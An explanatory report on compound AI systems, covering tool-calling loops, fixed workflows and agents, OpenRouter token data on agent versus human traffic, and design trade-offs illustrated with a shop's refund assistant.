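# From single completions to multi-model, tool-using AI systems, and what changes in deployment

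## What a compound AI system is and how it runs

A compound AI system is software that does a task through several interacting parts: calls to one or more language models, searches of stored documents, tools such as a payment service, and ordinary program code that connects them. Examples include a customer-service assistant that looks up an order and refunds it, and a coding assistant that runs the programs it writes. When companies first deployed language models, a person or program sent a prompt and got text back. Compound systems differ in what they cost and how they can go wrong, because one user request can set off many model calls and several actions in other software, some of which spend money or are hard to undo.

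### One prompt, one text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about three quarters of a word per token in English. The ratio differs in other languages, and two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which affects cost because providers bill by the token.

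A model call is one request to a model, sent by a person or a program. The context is all the text the model receives for that call: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, any attached documents and anything kept from earlier steps. Contexts have a size limit. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, the newest Claude models can take a million tokens, though accuracy and recall fall as the context fills up.

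In a single completion, a model receives one prompt, returns one text and takes no other action. Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a kettle that arrived cracked. The shop can answer with a single completion by sending the model its instructions, its help pages on returns and the customer's message, which total 6,000 tokens (roughly 4,500 words). The model returns a 300-token reply (about 225 words).

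The reply may be a good one, but the customer still has no refund. The model's knowledge ends with its training, so it has no information about what the kettle cost or when it arrived unless someone pastes in the order record. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Toolformer* that making models larger only partly fixes this. They also found models weak at exact arithmetic and unaware of the passage of time, which matters when a returns policy sets a deadline. The model also can't issue the refund, because it can only produce text, as Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*.

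The third limit is that nothing checks the text before the customer reads it. Even a model that reviews its own reasoning before answering cannot compare its draft with an order record it never received. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) argues more broadly that single models cannot reliably verify their output, whatever their size, which is a little too strong now that some models do review their reasoning.

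Many tasks, such as summaries, translations and general questions, need no outside data or action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* recommends leaving tools out of such tasks, because every tool call adds at least one more round trip between the software and the model.

### The tool-calling loop

Tools give a model current data and a way to act. A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, that the surrounding software run a function, such as a search or a refund. The model itself runs nothing. The procedure is much the same at every large provider, and in OpenAI's *Function calling* one of the sample tools happens to issue refunds for lost orders. For the shop's order lookup it goes like this:

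1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message along with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it needs. The order lookup, for instance, needs an order number. These descriptions enter the context, and the provider bills them as input.
2. The model returns a tool call instead of an answer. The call consists of the tool's name and the arguments, in a format that a program can read directly.
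3. The software runs the lookup with its own database credentials. The model sees neither the credentials nor the code.
4. The software appends the tool call and its result to the context.
5. The software calls the model again with the whole enlarged context. The model either emits another tool call, in which case the software runs that one too, or writes its final text.

The fifth step explains much of the system's cost and speed. The model works only from the context it is given, so the software has to resend the history each time. Ordinary chat works the same way. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, every turn of a conversation sends the whole context again, so people who type very little can still use many tokens.

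A model's reply may include several tool calls, which the software can run at the same time. For some tools, including web search, the provider runs the loop on its own servers. One request from the shop may then lead to several searches, with the model reading the results of each, before the shop gets a response. A company that counts only the requests it sends will therefore undercount the work they trigger.

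A correctly formatted tool call can still be wrong. Providers can guarantee that a call matches the format in the tool's description, but not that its arguments are correct. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the model may fill in New York. Inventing an order number for a refund would be a more expensive mistake. OpenAI recommends that code supply any argument the software already knows, such as the order number, instead of having the model fill it in. Tool descriptions have begun to follow a shared format, the Model Context Protocol.

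### Fixed workflows, agents and the word "agent"

*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", which may be repeated model calls, document searches or external tools. A system with only one model call can qualify if another component, such as a search, handles part of the task. These systems also include ordinary code, which is easy to overlook. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference set of 48 open-source projects that cover the path from data collection through training to daily operation. Together, the projects pulled in 11,508 software packages and about 392 million lines of code.

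Compound systems differ most in what determines the order of the steps. In a fixed workflow, the developers write the order in advance. The workflow may branch, sending refund requests one way and technical questions another, but no model adds new steps as it runs. In an agent, a model chooses each step until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction and adds that most agents are simple to build because they are little more than a model using tools in a loop.

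The orchestrator is the code or model that decides which part runs next and passes results between parts. In a fixed workflow, it is ordinary code. In an agent, a model decides what runs next, but code still passes the results. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes a design in which code stores the user's request, the intermediate reasoning and the tool results, and supplies them to the model at every round.

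The number of model calls affects the cost of running the system, and it varies by type of application. Weber found one call per task in a plain chat, two in a typical "copilot" built into office software, a number set by the process in a workflow, and an open-ended number in coding agents. Developers of agents therefore often cap the number of rounds.

Many sources call all of these systems "agents". Some writers, including Weber, use the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns text. Others require tools, planning, or control over the order of steps. Anthropic groups workflows and agents together as "agentic systems". In *Building effective agents*, a short note on the Anthropic article of the same name, the software developer Simon Willison complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone shares their definition.

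Weber examined 22 systems and found that vendors who changed a product's label from "copilot" to "agent" had usually changed the product as well. The older software proposed single steps for the user to confirm, while the newer software plans and carries out several steps and shows the user the outcome. This is one researcher's reading of documents that came largely from the vendors, and the sample was not meant to be representative. The findings still suggest that readers should check what any figure about "agents" counts, since the word may cover anything from a saved prompt to a program that works unattended.

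### How the practice developed

The simplest compound system is the prompt chain, in which software puts the output of one model call into the prompt of the next. A program might have the model write an outline, check the outline against some criteria, and then have the model write the full document. Splitting the work this way makes each call's task easier, but the final result takes longer.

Retrieval dealt with the problem of fixed knowledge. Weber traces retrieval-augmented generation to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. In its usual form today, software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector too, searches for the passages with the most similar vectors without involving the model, and inserts them into the prompt.

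In *ReAct* (October 2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted PaLM, a large Google model, to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. On questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. It got 27.4% of these questions exactly right, slightly fewer than the 29.4% it got by reasoning without tools. It checked factual claims more accurately with tools, scoring 60.9% against 56.3% without them. The large gains came in interactive tasks, where ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 in a simulated web shop.

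Yao and colleagues also read 200 of the Wikipedia runs by hand. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. With tools, however, faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same step, and unhelpful search results caused another 23%.

Schick and colleagues trained a model to use tools instead of prompting it to. They had a small model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran those calls, and kept only the ones that made the following words easier to predict. Specifically, they kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L⁺ is the prediction error when the model has both the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. After training on the remaining examples, the model completed factual statements better than GPT-3,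 which is about 25 times its size. It could make only one tool call per input in these tests, so it was not yet an agent.

The technique reached commercial products in 2023. OpenAI added "function calling" to its developer interface, then late that year changed the term to "tools" to cover more than functions, according to Kommunicate, a vendor of customer-service chatbots.

Zaharia and colleagues published their essay on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory in February 2024, when, by a count at the software company Databricks, 60% of applications built on language models already used retrieval. They gave four reasons for expecting compound systems to last:

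- Engineering can raise quality faster than training. They imagined a model that solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might bring that to 35%, while a system that draws many candidate programs from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%.
- Systems can use current data and can respect access rights, for example by answering only from files that the user may open.
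- Developers can control a system more tightly than a model, by filtering what it produces or checking it against sources.
- Applications differ in how much quality they need and can pay for. Code suggestions must be cheap, whereas a client might gladly pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion that a single model call attempts for a few cents.

The points about data, access and control have held up best, since no improvement in a model will give it a shop's order records. The argument from quality rested on made-up percentages, and its strength depends on how good single models are at the time. Some measurements now support the argument from cost. In three case studies, Gravara and colleagues used compound designs to cut response times by up to 60% and costs by up to 71%. These designs were slightly less accurate than a single large model, coming within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of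 it.

Starting in late 2024, developers also released reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI notes that users pay for these hidden tokens as output. A single call can now do some of the planning and self-checking that used to take a chain of prompts, but it still can't open the order database.

### The refund request in eight calls

The compound version of the shop's assistant has three tools, which fetch an order, fetch the refund policy and issue a refund. It makes eight model calls. The context starts at 6,000 tokens, as in the single completion, though tool descriptions now replace some of the help-page text. It then grows by 2,000 tokens per call, of which 300 are the previous call's output and 1,700 are an allowance for tool results and further instructions.

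| Call | What the model writes | What the software does next | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of what the customer wants | Opens a case | 6,000 |
| 2 | A tool call for the order | Fetches the order record | 8,000 |
| 3 | A tool call for the policy | Fetches the refund policy | 10,000 |
| 4 | A decision, with reasons | Records the decision | 12,000 |
| 5 | A tool call for the refund | Issues the refund | 14,000 |
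| 6 | A note on the payment confirmation | Updates the case | 16,000 |
| 7 | A reply to the customer | Holds the reply | 18,000 |
| 8 | A check of the reply against order and policy | Sends the reply | 20,000 |

Call number *k* processes 6,000 + 2,000 × (*k* − 1) input tokens, so the eight calls together process 104,000 input tokens and generate 2,400 output tokens. The single completion used 6,000 and 300. Output is eight times as large, but input is more than seventeen times as large because each call also processes the material accumulated from earlier calls, which accounts for 56,000 of the 104,000 tokens. The added cost depends on token prices and whether the provider charges less for text it has already processed.

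Developers could write these eight steps as a fixed workflow, or give a model the three tools and let it choose its own steps. An agent might need fewer calls if it fetched the order and the policy together, or more if the customer had left out the order number. In either design, the position of the last check matters, because call 8 can stop a bad letter but runs after the money has gone out.

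## How far use has moved from single completions

How far use has moved from single completions to compound systems depends on what one counts. In the refund example, one customer has one exchange with the shop whether the assistant makes one model call or eight. Moving from one call to eight would therefore not change the number of users or sessions, where a session means all the model calls and tool calls in one continuing interaction. It would increase the number of model calls eightfold and the number of tokens almost seventeenfold.

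| Measure | Single completion | Eight-call version | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 1 | How much work each user sets off |
| Sessions | 1 | 1 | The steps inside the session |
| Model calls | 1 | 8 | The size of each call, and whether developers or a model chose the order |
| Tokens | 6,300 | 106,400 | That most of the input is repeated text |
| Spending | Depends on prices | Depends on prices and on any discount for repeated text | Free use, price changes and the work done per dollar |

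Most of the public figures are in tokens, the measure that makes the shift look largest.

### What 100 trillion tokens showed

Much of the evidence comes from one company, OpenRouter, whose gateway gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, concentrating on November 2024 to November 2025. For each request, they could see when it arrived, which model handled it, how many tokens went in and out, and whether the model called a tool, but not the text of the prompt or reply.

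They concluded that use was moving from single answers towards "agentic inference", in which models plan, call tools and work across long contexts. They relied on four trends:

- Requests became longer. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400.
- Reasoning models went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year.
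- A growing share of tokens came from requests that ended in a tool call.
- Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50%.

The first two trends could occur without any agents. Prompts also grow when people paste in documents or keep a long chat going, and the authors mention both. The reported prompt lengths are approximate, since a separate chart puts the average for prompt and output together at just over 5,400 tokens, less than the figure for prompts alone. The reasoning share counts every token that goes through a reasoning model, including those from a single question and answer, so it rises whenever a provider replaces an older model with one that reasons.

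Tool calls are better evidence, because a model that calls a tool is part of a larger system. This series probably understates the traffic of such systems. In the refund example, only three of the eight calls end in a tool call, and they account for about 31% of the tokens. Individual customers can also noticeably affect the series. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute a spike in May 2025 largely to one large account, but report a steady rise otherwise.

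The evidence for the programming figure is limited. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In an agent's prompt, those characters are probably the developer's standing instructions, so the label may reflect the application's purpose more than the user's request. Consistent tagging began only in May 2025, so it is unclear which months the 11% for "early 2025" covers. The study's text also describes the series as a share of tokens, while the chart's caption calls it a share of queries.

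### The claim about the median request

Aubakirova and colleagues infer from these trends that the median request "is no longer a simple question or isolated instruction" but part of an agent-like loop. A claim about the median, the middle request when all are ranked, requires a count of requests. The study instead reports averages and shares of tokens, which a minority of very long requests can dominate.

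The study's own numbers suggest that this happened. Programming prompts routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in all other categories stayed short and changed little. Suppose programming prompts averaged 20,000 tokens and made up half of all prompt tokens. The average request had 6,000 prompt tokens, so programming supplied 3,000 of them, and its share of requests was

3,000 / 20,000 = 15%.

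Elsewhere the authors say programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. At that ratio, programming would need 20% to 25% of requests to reach half of the tokens. By either calculation, roughly three quarters or more of requests were about something else. Agents may have made some of those requests too, but the growth in prompt length, which the authors treat as a sign of agent use, came mainly from programming.

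Later figures from OpenRouter also count against the claim. The company now labels some of its customers' accounts as agentic, by a method described below. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that these accounts made up 8% of tokens in October 2025, a month within the study's period. Agents send long requests, so their share of requests was probably smaller. OpenRouter also has a "mixed" label, which could include some agents, but it would have to include a great many for the claim to hold. The study is more cautious a paragraph later, predicting that agentic use will take over the majority "soon enough, if not already".

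By 2026 the claim had become more plausible, at least for some models. ontargetish's *AI agents now burn more tokens than humans, blowing enterprise budgets*, a second-hand account for sales teams, reports that 55% of requests to one frontier model included tools and 46% of the replies ended in a tool call. The last step of a loop usually ends in ordinary text, so more than half of that model's requests may well have been part of loops. But figures for one model don't show what the median request looks like across a gateway that carries hundreds of models.

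### Agents and humans on OpenRouter in 2026

In August 2026 Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data, published figures that split the gateway's tokens between agents and humans. Walker's later OpenRouter newsletter, *Cache is Crucial* (2026), explains that every month the company classifies each API key, the credential a customer's software uses to identify itself, as agentic, human or mixed. The signals include how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly one request follows another. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), a critical review of the figures, counts seven signals and points out that OpenRouter has not published how it weights them, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the split.

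By these labels, agents were using about five times as many tokens as humans in August, 7.3 trillion compared with 1.4 trillion. Over the preceding six months, agent use had grown 14-fold and human use 2.8-fold. By the last week of September, agents were using about seven times as many tokens as humans. EconoTimes reports that agentic keys accounted for 76% of the platform's 790 trillion tokens in October.

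Secondary reports on the August figures disagree about the year agents overtook humans, the period the volumes cover, and how much of the agents' traffic was repeated text.

The crossover must have come in February 2026, since Walker's newsletter gives the day as February 6 and agentic keys still had only 8% of tokens in October 2025. Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer as agentic token usage jumps 14x* (2026) gives the year as 2025, repeating an error from the technology site The Decoder.

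The volumes are almost certainly daily. Downing (2026) reports the same two numbers in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, while *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* calls them weekly. A weekly total of 8.7 trillion would be less than 40 trillion a month, but OpenRouter's home page advertised more than 300 trillion a month in September. OpenRouter was already handling about 28 trillion a week in June, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, which reports on a talk with the company's chief operating officer. A daily total of 8.7 trillion would be about 270 trillion a month, which is close to the advertised figure.

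The growth rates are consistent with this. Dividing 7.3 trillion by 14 and 1.4 trillion by 2.8 gives about 0.5 trillion each for agents and humans in early February, when the two were level, or about 1 trillion together. EconoTimes reports that October's total was nearly 25 times January's, which puts January's at about 32 trillion, or 1 trillion a day.

The mistake also affects other claims. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* warns that a single program, Hermes Agent, used 1.5 trillion tokens in one week, which it puts at about 20% of all agent traffic. But agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a day, or about 51 trillion a week, so the share is about 3%.

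The third disagreement concerns the prefix cache, which stores the computation for the start of a context so that later calls can reuse it at lower cost. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* attributes to Walker the figure that roughly 70% of agents' tokens are cached. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) gives over 85%, from an a16z newsletter that used Walker's charts. The review suggests that the two figures may measure different things. In OpenRouter's series, the cached share rose from about 60% in January to just under 90% in September, so the higher figure better matches August.

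OpenRouter bases the agentic label on a system's outward behavior, which doesn't show whether a model or a developer chose its steps. The shop's refund assistant would probably be labeled agentic because it makes rapid calls and uses tools, even if its developers had written every step in advance. An agent that waits for a person to approve each action might look human. The label also covers all of a key's traffic for the month, so a company that runs a chat service and an agent on one key gets a single label for both. The split is best read as one between traffic that software drives and traffic that follows the pace of a person typing. On that reading, the change during 2026 is large and well supported, but it does not show how much of the software-driven traffic came from agents and how much from fixed workflows.

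### Tokens and spending

Agents' lead over humans is smaller when measured in spending rather than tokens. Most of what an agent processes is context resent from earlier steps. In September, about 87% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter were cached input, 12% were new input and 1% were output. About 12% of humans' tokens were output, and most of the rest were new input.

Providers charge very different prices for new input, cached input and output. In October, Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's models, cost $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 per million of cached input and $10 per million of output. OpenRouter calculates that a million agent tokens cost about $0.51 at those prices, compared with $2.08 if nothing came from the cache. The calculation leaves out the fee that some providers charge for storing a prompt in the cache.

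Output makes up 12% of human tokens, and OpenRouter says only that new input makes up the majority, so new input must be between 50% and 88%, with the remainder cached. At the same prices, a million human tokens would cost between $2.28 and $2.96, about five times as much as a million agent tokens. If both groups used Sonnet 5, agents would spend only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as humans, despite using seven times as many tokens. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* gives a similar ratio for August, a rough estimate of about two. The true ratio could be higher or lower, because agents and humans may favour models at different prices.

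EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the week of January 5 and the week of November 16, paid token use grew 44-fold, spending grew 7.6-fold and the average price per token fell by 83%. In the last four weeks of that period, token use rose 39% from the previous four weeks, while spending did not grow. The figures exclude free models, subscriptions, resellers and customers who bring their own keys from other providers.

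Cheaper models explain part of the gap. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, found that Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half by the summer. Over the same period, token volume nearly tripled and OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Customers who switch to a much cheaper model can afford to waste tokens, so some of the added tokens may represent little added work. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* describes agents that download irrelevant files or keep repeating a failed step, which raises the token count without getting anything done.

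Spending is a better guide than token counts to how much customers value the new systems, but it can fall even as use grows. When prices drop, a company can do more work with agents and still pay less.

### Whose traffic the gateway carries

Even a perfect count of OpenRouter's traffic would cover a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter estimates that it handles about 1% of the world's inference (the running of trained models), according to SaaStr. a16z's *State of AI* page put OpenRouter's traffic at over 1 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, when OpenAI's developer interface alone handled about 8.6 trillion. Tunguz (2026), in *Model release exhaustion*, points out that OpenRouter's data excludes traffic on the services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves.

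That gap could bias the results in either direction. OpenRouter's data leaves out ChatGPT, where many people ask a question and read the answer, so it may overstate the share of agents in general use. It also leaves out coding agents that run on their makers' own services, such as OpenAI's Codex, which may lead it to understate that share.

OpenRouter's customers also differ from the public and from large companies. Most are developers, who have more use for coding agents than other people do. In the 2025 study, roleplay, mostly interactive fiction and games, accounted for about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models. A bank's or a hospital's use is unlikely to look like that. Because the customers selected themselves, the platform's scale doesn't make them a representative sample, although Aubakirova and colleagues cite its global scale and diversity in calling it "a representative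 lens" on how people use language models. Summer holidays are a smaller problem for the August comparison, because they reduce human use and so exaggerate the agents' lead.

Figures from OpenAI's business customers provide a partial check, because they come from outside the gateway and count only output tokens, which rereading does not inflate. PPC Land, citing the a16z newsletter, reports that output at the typical firm has roughly doubled, while firms in the top tenth have increased theirs more than 17-fold since April 2025 and now produce about eight times as much as the typical firm. In the information sector, which includes technology companies, the top tenth grew 32.5-fold. The heaviest users have also adopted more of the add-ons that extend a model beyond chat, taking up plug-ins at about twice the typical firm's rate and "skills" at about six times. These figures support the view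 that use is changing, but much of the change is in a minority of firms and would not show in an average across all customers.

Some of the fastest growth rates are weak evidence of how much a tool is used. The same newsletter reports that legal workers' adoption of Codex rose 108-fold between February and August 2026, faster than any other profession's. Moses Sternstein, who writes the newsletter, questions how much of this rise reflects demand from lawyers and how much reflects the product's general rollout. The number of legal workers using Codex in February may also have been very small.

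Anthropic's Economic Index measures use by conversation, sampling conversations with Claude through a system designed to protect users' privacy. A few enormous contexts affect this measure less than they affect a token count, but a two-message chat counts as much as a long working session. Comparisons over time have also been unreliable, because until 2026 each issue drew on a single seven-day sample. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead draws on conversations sampled every day, which show that use follows the working week. A change between two earlier issues could therefore reflect a holiday or a product launch in one of the sampled weeks.

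AI use looks least widespread when measured by the number of people who use it. Research by the security company LayerX, which PPC Land also cites, found in May 2026 that about 18% of employees at large organisations used AI tools in a given week. That figure includes every kind of use, from a single question to a team of agents, so the share who worked with agents was smaller. By then, agents had accounted for more tokens than humans on OpenRouter for about three months.

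## Deciding how much structure and autonomy a task needs

A shop building a refund assistant has to decide how many model calls the task needs, and whether its developers or a model should choose the order of those calls. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends starting with the simplest design that works and adding complexity only when the task demands it, which Willison calls a sensible warning. Each addition brings more cost, more delay and more places for an error to start, so it should fix a failure that the developers have seen.

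### Seven structures, from one call to a team

A single call suits a task when the material fits in the prompt and a person will read the result before it has any effect, such as summarising a complaint. One call is no longer enough when the answers contain invented or outdated facts, or when the prompt holds so many instructions that the model follows only some of them.

In a fixed chain of prompts, ordinary code can check each result before passing it to the next call and, for instance, reject a summary that lacks an order number. Chains suit work whose steps rarely change, such as writing a product description and then translating it. If developers keep adding exceptions, or an early mistake passes unnoticed through every later step, a chain is probably the wrong choice.

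In a branching workflow, a model or a simple rule sorts each request into a category, usually near the start, and code sends it down a path with its own prompts and tools. This works when the categories are distinct and the sorting is accurate. Sorting mistakes can be hard to spot because the wrong path may still produce a fluent answer. If a growing number of requests are marked "other", the categories probably no longer fit the work.

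Calls can also run in parallel. Developers may split a job into independent parts, such as the pages of a scanned contract, or ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Voting needs answers that software can compare, such as "refund" and "refuse", so it suits classification better than letter-writing. The extra calls are wasted if the answers nearly always match, and voting does harm when they agree on the same mistake.

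In a generate-and-check loop, one call produces a draft, a second call or a program tests it, and any problems found are fed back for another attempt. Anthropic recommends the loop when the criteria are clear and revision measurably improves the result. Writing code that must pass a set of tests is an obvious case. A checker with vague criteria may approve everything or keep prompting changes that don't improve the draft. Every round adds delay and cost, as Gravara and colleagues point out, so developers usually need to cap the number of rounds.

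A single agent has a set of tools and chooses its own steps. It suits tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last, such as tracing a software fault, and in which a wrong step is easy to undo. Developers can judge whether an agent suits a task by reading its traces, the recorded sequences of calls, inputs, outputs and actions. If the agent takes the same steps nearly every time, they can write those steps as a fixed workflow. Repeated steps, runs that stop too early and unexpected actions suggest that the agent has too much freedom or too little information.

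In an orchestrator system, a lead model divides the task, gives each part to an agent with its own context, and combines the results. The lead model chooses the parts as the system runs, whereas developers define them beforehand for ordinary parallel calls. Anthropic suggests this design when nobody can predict the parts, as with a program change that may touch many files or a search across many sources. When the task doesn't suit the design, the agents duplicate one another's work, wait for one another, or return contradictory findings.

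### Choosing a structure for the refund

A fixed workflow with one branch is enough for the cracked kettle. The shop knows the steps beforehand: read the message, fetch the order and the policy, decide, pay and reply. A single call can't fetch the order or issue the refund. An agent could do both, but letting it choose the sequence of steps adds little here, and it might pay before reading the policy.

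The branch should come between the decision and the payment. The software issues the refund if the purchase falls within the deadline, the policy covers the damage, and the refund is no larger than the price paid. All other cases go to an employee. In the eight-call version, this check comes before call 5, so it can stop a wrong payment. Ordinary code can compare the amount and date with the order record, so the check needs no extra model call.

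An agent makes more sense for requests that don't follow this path. A customer might write about three orders, one of them already partly refunded, and ask to exchange another. Developers can't write steps for every such case, so the shop could let an agent search the records and propose a solution without giving it access to the payment tool.

A team of agents wouldn't help with the ordinary refund. The decision requires both the order and the policy, and payment has to wait for the decision. Only the two lookups can run at the same time, and the software can do that without giving each its own agent.

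### What companies had deployed by late 2025

Most teams with working systems also fixed the steps in advance. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the interview cases were in production and six were in pilots. They based their main results on the 86 of 306 survey responses that concerned systems in production or in a pilot.

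Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows. One insurance system, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. Some of these pipelines had more than 20 subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, in an isolated environment where automated tests checked the changes before release.

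In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. The count restarts after each intervention, so a system that stops for approval after eight steps and then runs eight more is included in the 68%. Among systems with a reported number of models, 59% used more than one. The interviews suggest several reasons: some teams sent simple subtasks to cheaper models or needed a separate model for speech, while others kept an old model running because its replacement broke prompts and tests written for the old one.

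For evaluation, 74% of systems relied on human review and 52% used a model as a judge, often alongside human reviewers. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no standard set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons between versions in live use.

The teams said they fixed the sequence of steps to keep their systems controllable. They capped the number of steps because the problems were complex, a model's plans varied from run to run, and long runs were slow. Slowness mattered most for a few systems, such as voice agents, since 66% of surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge.

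These percentages are rough. Every survey question was optional, so the step figure is based on 60 systems, the evaluation figure on 31 and the model figure on only 22. Even a random sample of 22 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random because the researchers recruited through their professional networks and events about agents. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas and could take part only if company policy allowed it.

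The interviews and the survey also differ on some points. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own connecting code, while 61% of surveyed systems used an existing agent framework. Pan and colleagues did not inspect the systems themselves, and they warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Because they studied deployed systems, they also can't show whether failed projects used more or less autonomy. The study is good evidence that simple designs can reach production, but weaker evidence that they did so because they were simple.

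There is only indirect evidence that deployed systems have run longer since then. The growth in agents' token use on OpenRouter is consistent with longer runs, but more users or larger contexts would also increase it. Pan and colleagues found higher step counts when they included prototypes and research systems than for deployed systems alone. They interpret this as teams reducing autonomy before release, but it could also mean that later products would run longer. The 68% figure is for 2025, and there is no good reason to assume it still holds.

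### When more votes make answers worse

Developers have long called a model repeatedly to improve accuracy. Google, for instance, reported a record score for Gemini Ultra on a broad test of knowledge after having it answer each question 32 times and taking the majority answer. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens as the number of votes grows, using multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. On a set of 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000.

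The explanation is that a large enough vote returns whichever answer the model gives most often. Chen and colleagues call a question easy if that answer is right and hard if it is wrong. They measure difficulty as

d = P(most common wrong answer) − P(right answer),

where P is the probability that a single call gives the answer. A question is hard when d is above zero. On one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so more votes made that verdict almost certain to win. On a hard claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so d was 0.22. A single call had about a one in three chance of being right, while a vote among hundreds had almost none.

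For a whole set of questions, the result depends on the mix. Suppose there are two possible answers to each question and the calls are independent. The model is right 85% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 40% of the time on the hard half. The chance that more than half of the votes are right then changes as follows:

| Votes per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
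|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 63.9% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The easy questions soon have little left to gain, while the hard ones keep getting worse. For a mix like this one, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes, K*, from the share of easy questions (α) and the model's accuracy on easy questions (p₁) and hard ones (p₂):

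K* = 2 × ln[(α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For this mix of questions, the best number of votes, K*, is 3.96. An odd number avoids ties, so in practice that means three or five votes, which are almost equally accurate. The best number differs for other mixes, and if enough questions are easy, more votes always help. Chen and colleagues also had the model discard answers it judged wrong before the vote, but accuracy could still rise and then fall as votes were added.

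Their experiments covered only questions with a few possible answers. The arithmetic applies to any model, although fewer questions will be hard for a stronger one. Voting corrects occasional slips, but if the shop's model misreads an ambiguous clause in the refund policy most of the time, asking it nine times will only make the wrong refusal look better supported. The shop can tell which kind of error it has by running past cases with known outcomes several times each and checking whether the most common decision is the right one.

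### What several agents add

The best-known case for using several agents is Claude's research feature, which Anthropic described in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research, saves the plan outside its context to avoid losing it, and starts subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent works in its own context and returns only its findings, so the lead agent doesn't have to process every page. Another agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

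In Anthropic's internal test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. One task was to name the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed. Early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 subagents for a simple query, according to Anthropic's list of failures in Willison's note on the article.

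The team of agents also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), an unofficial summary of the article, reports that the team used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and a single agent four times as many. Token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in scores on a test of web browsing. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore have come from the extra tokens, and a single agent given as many might have closed part of the gap.

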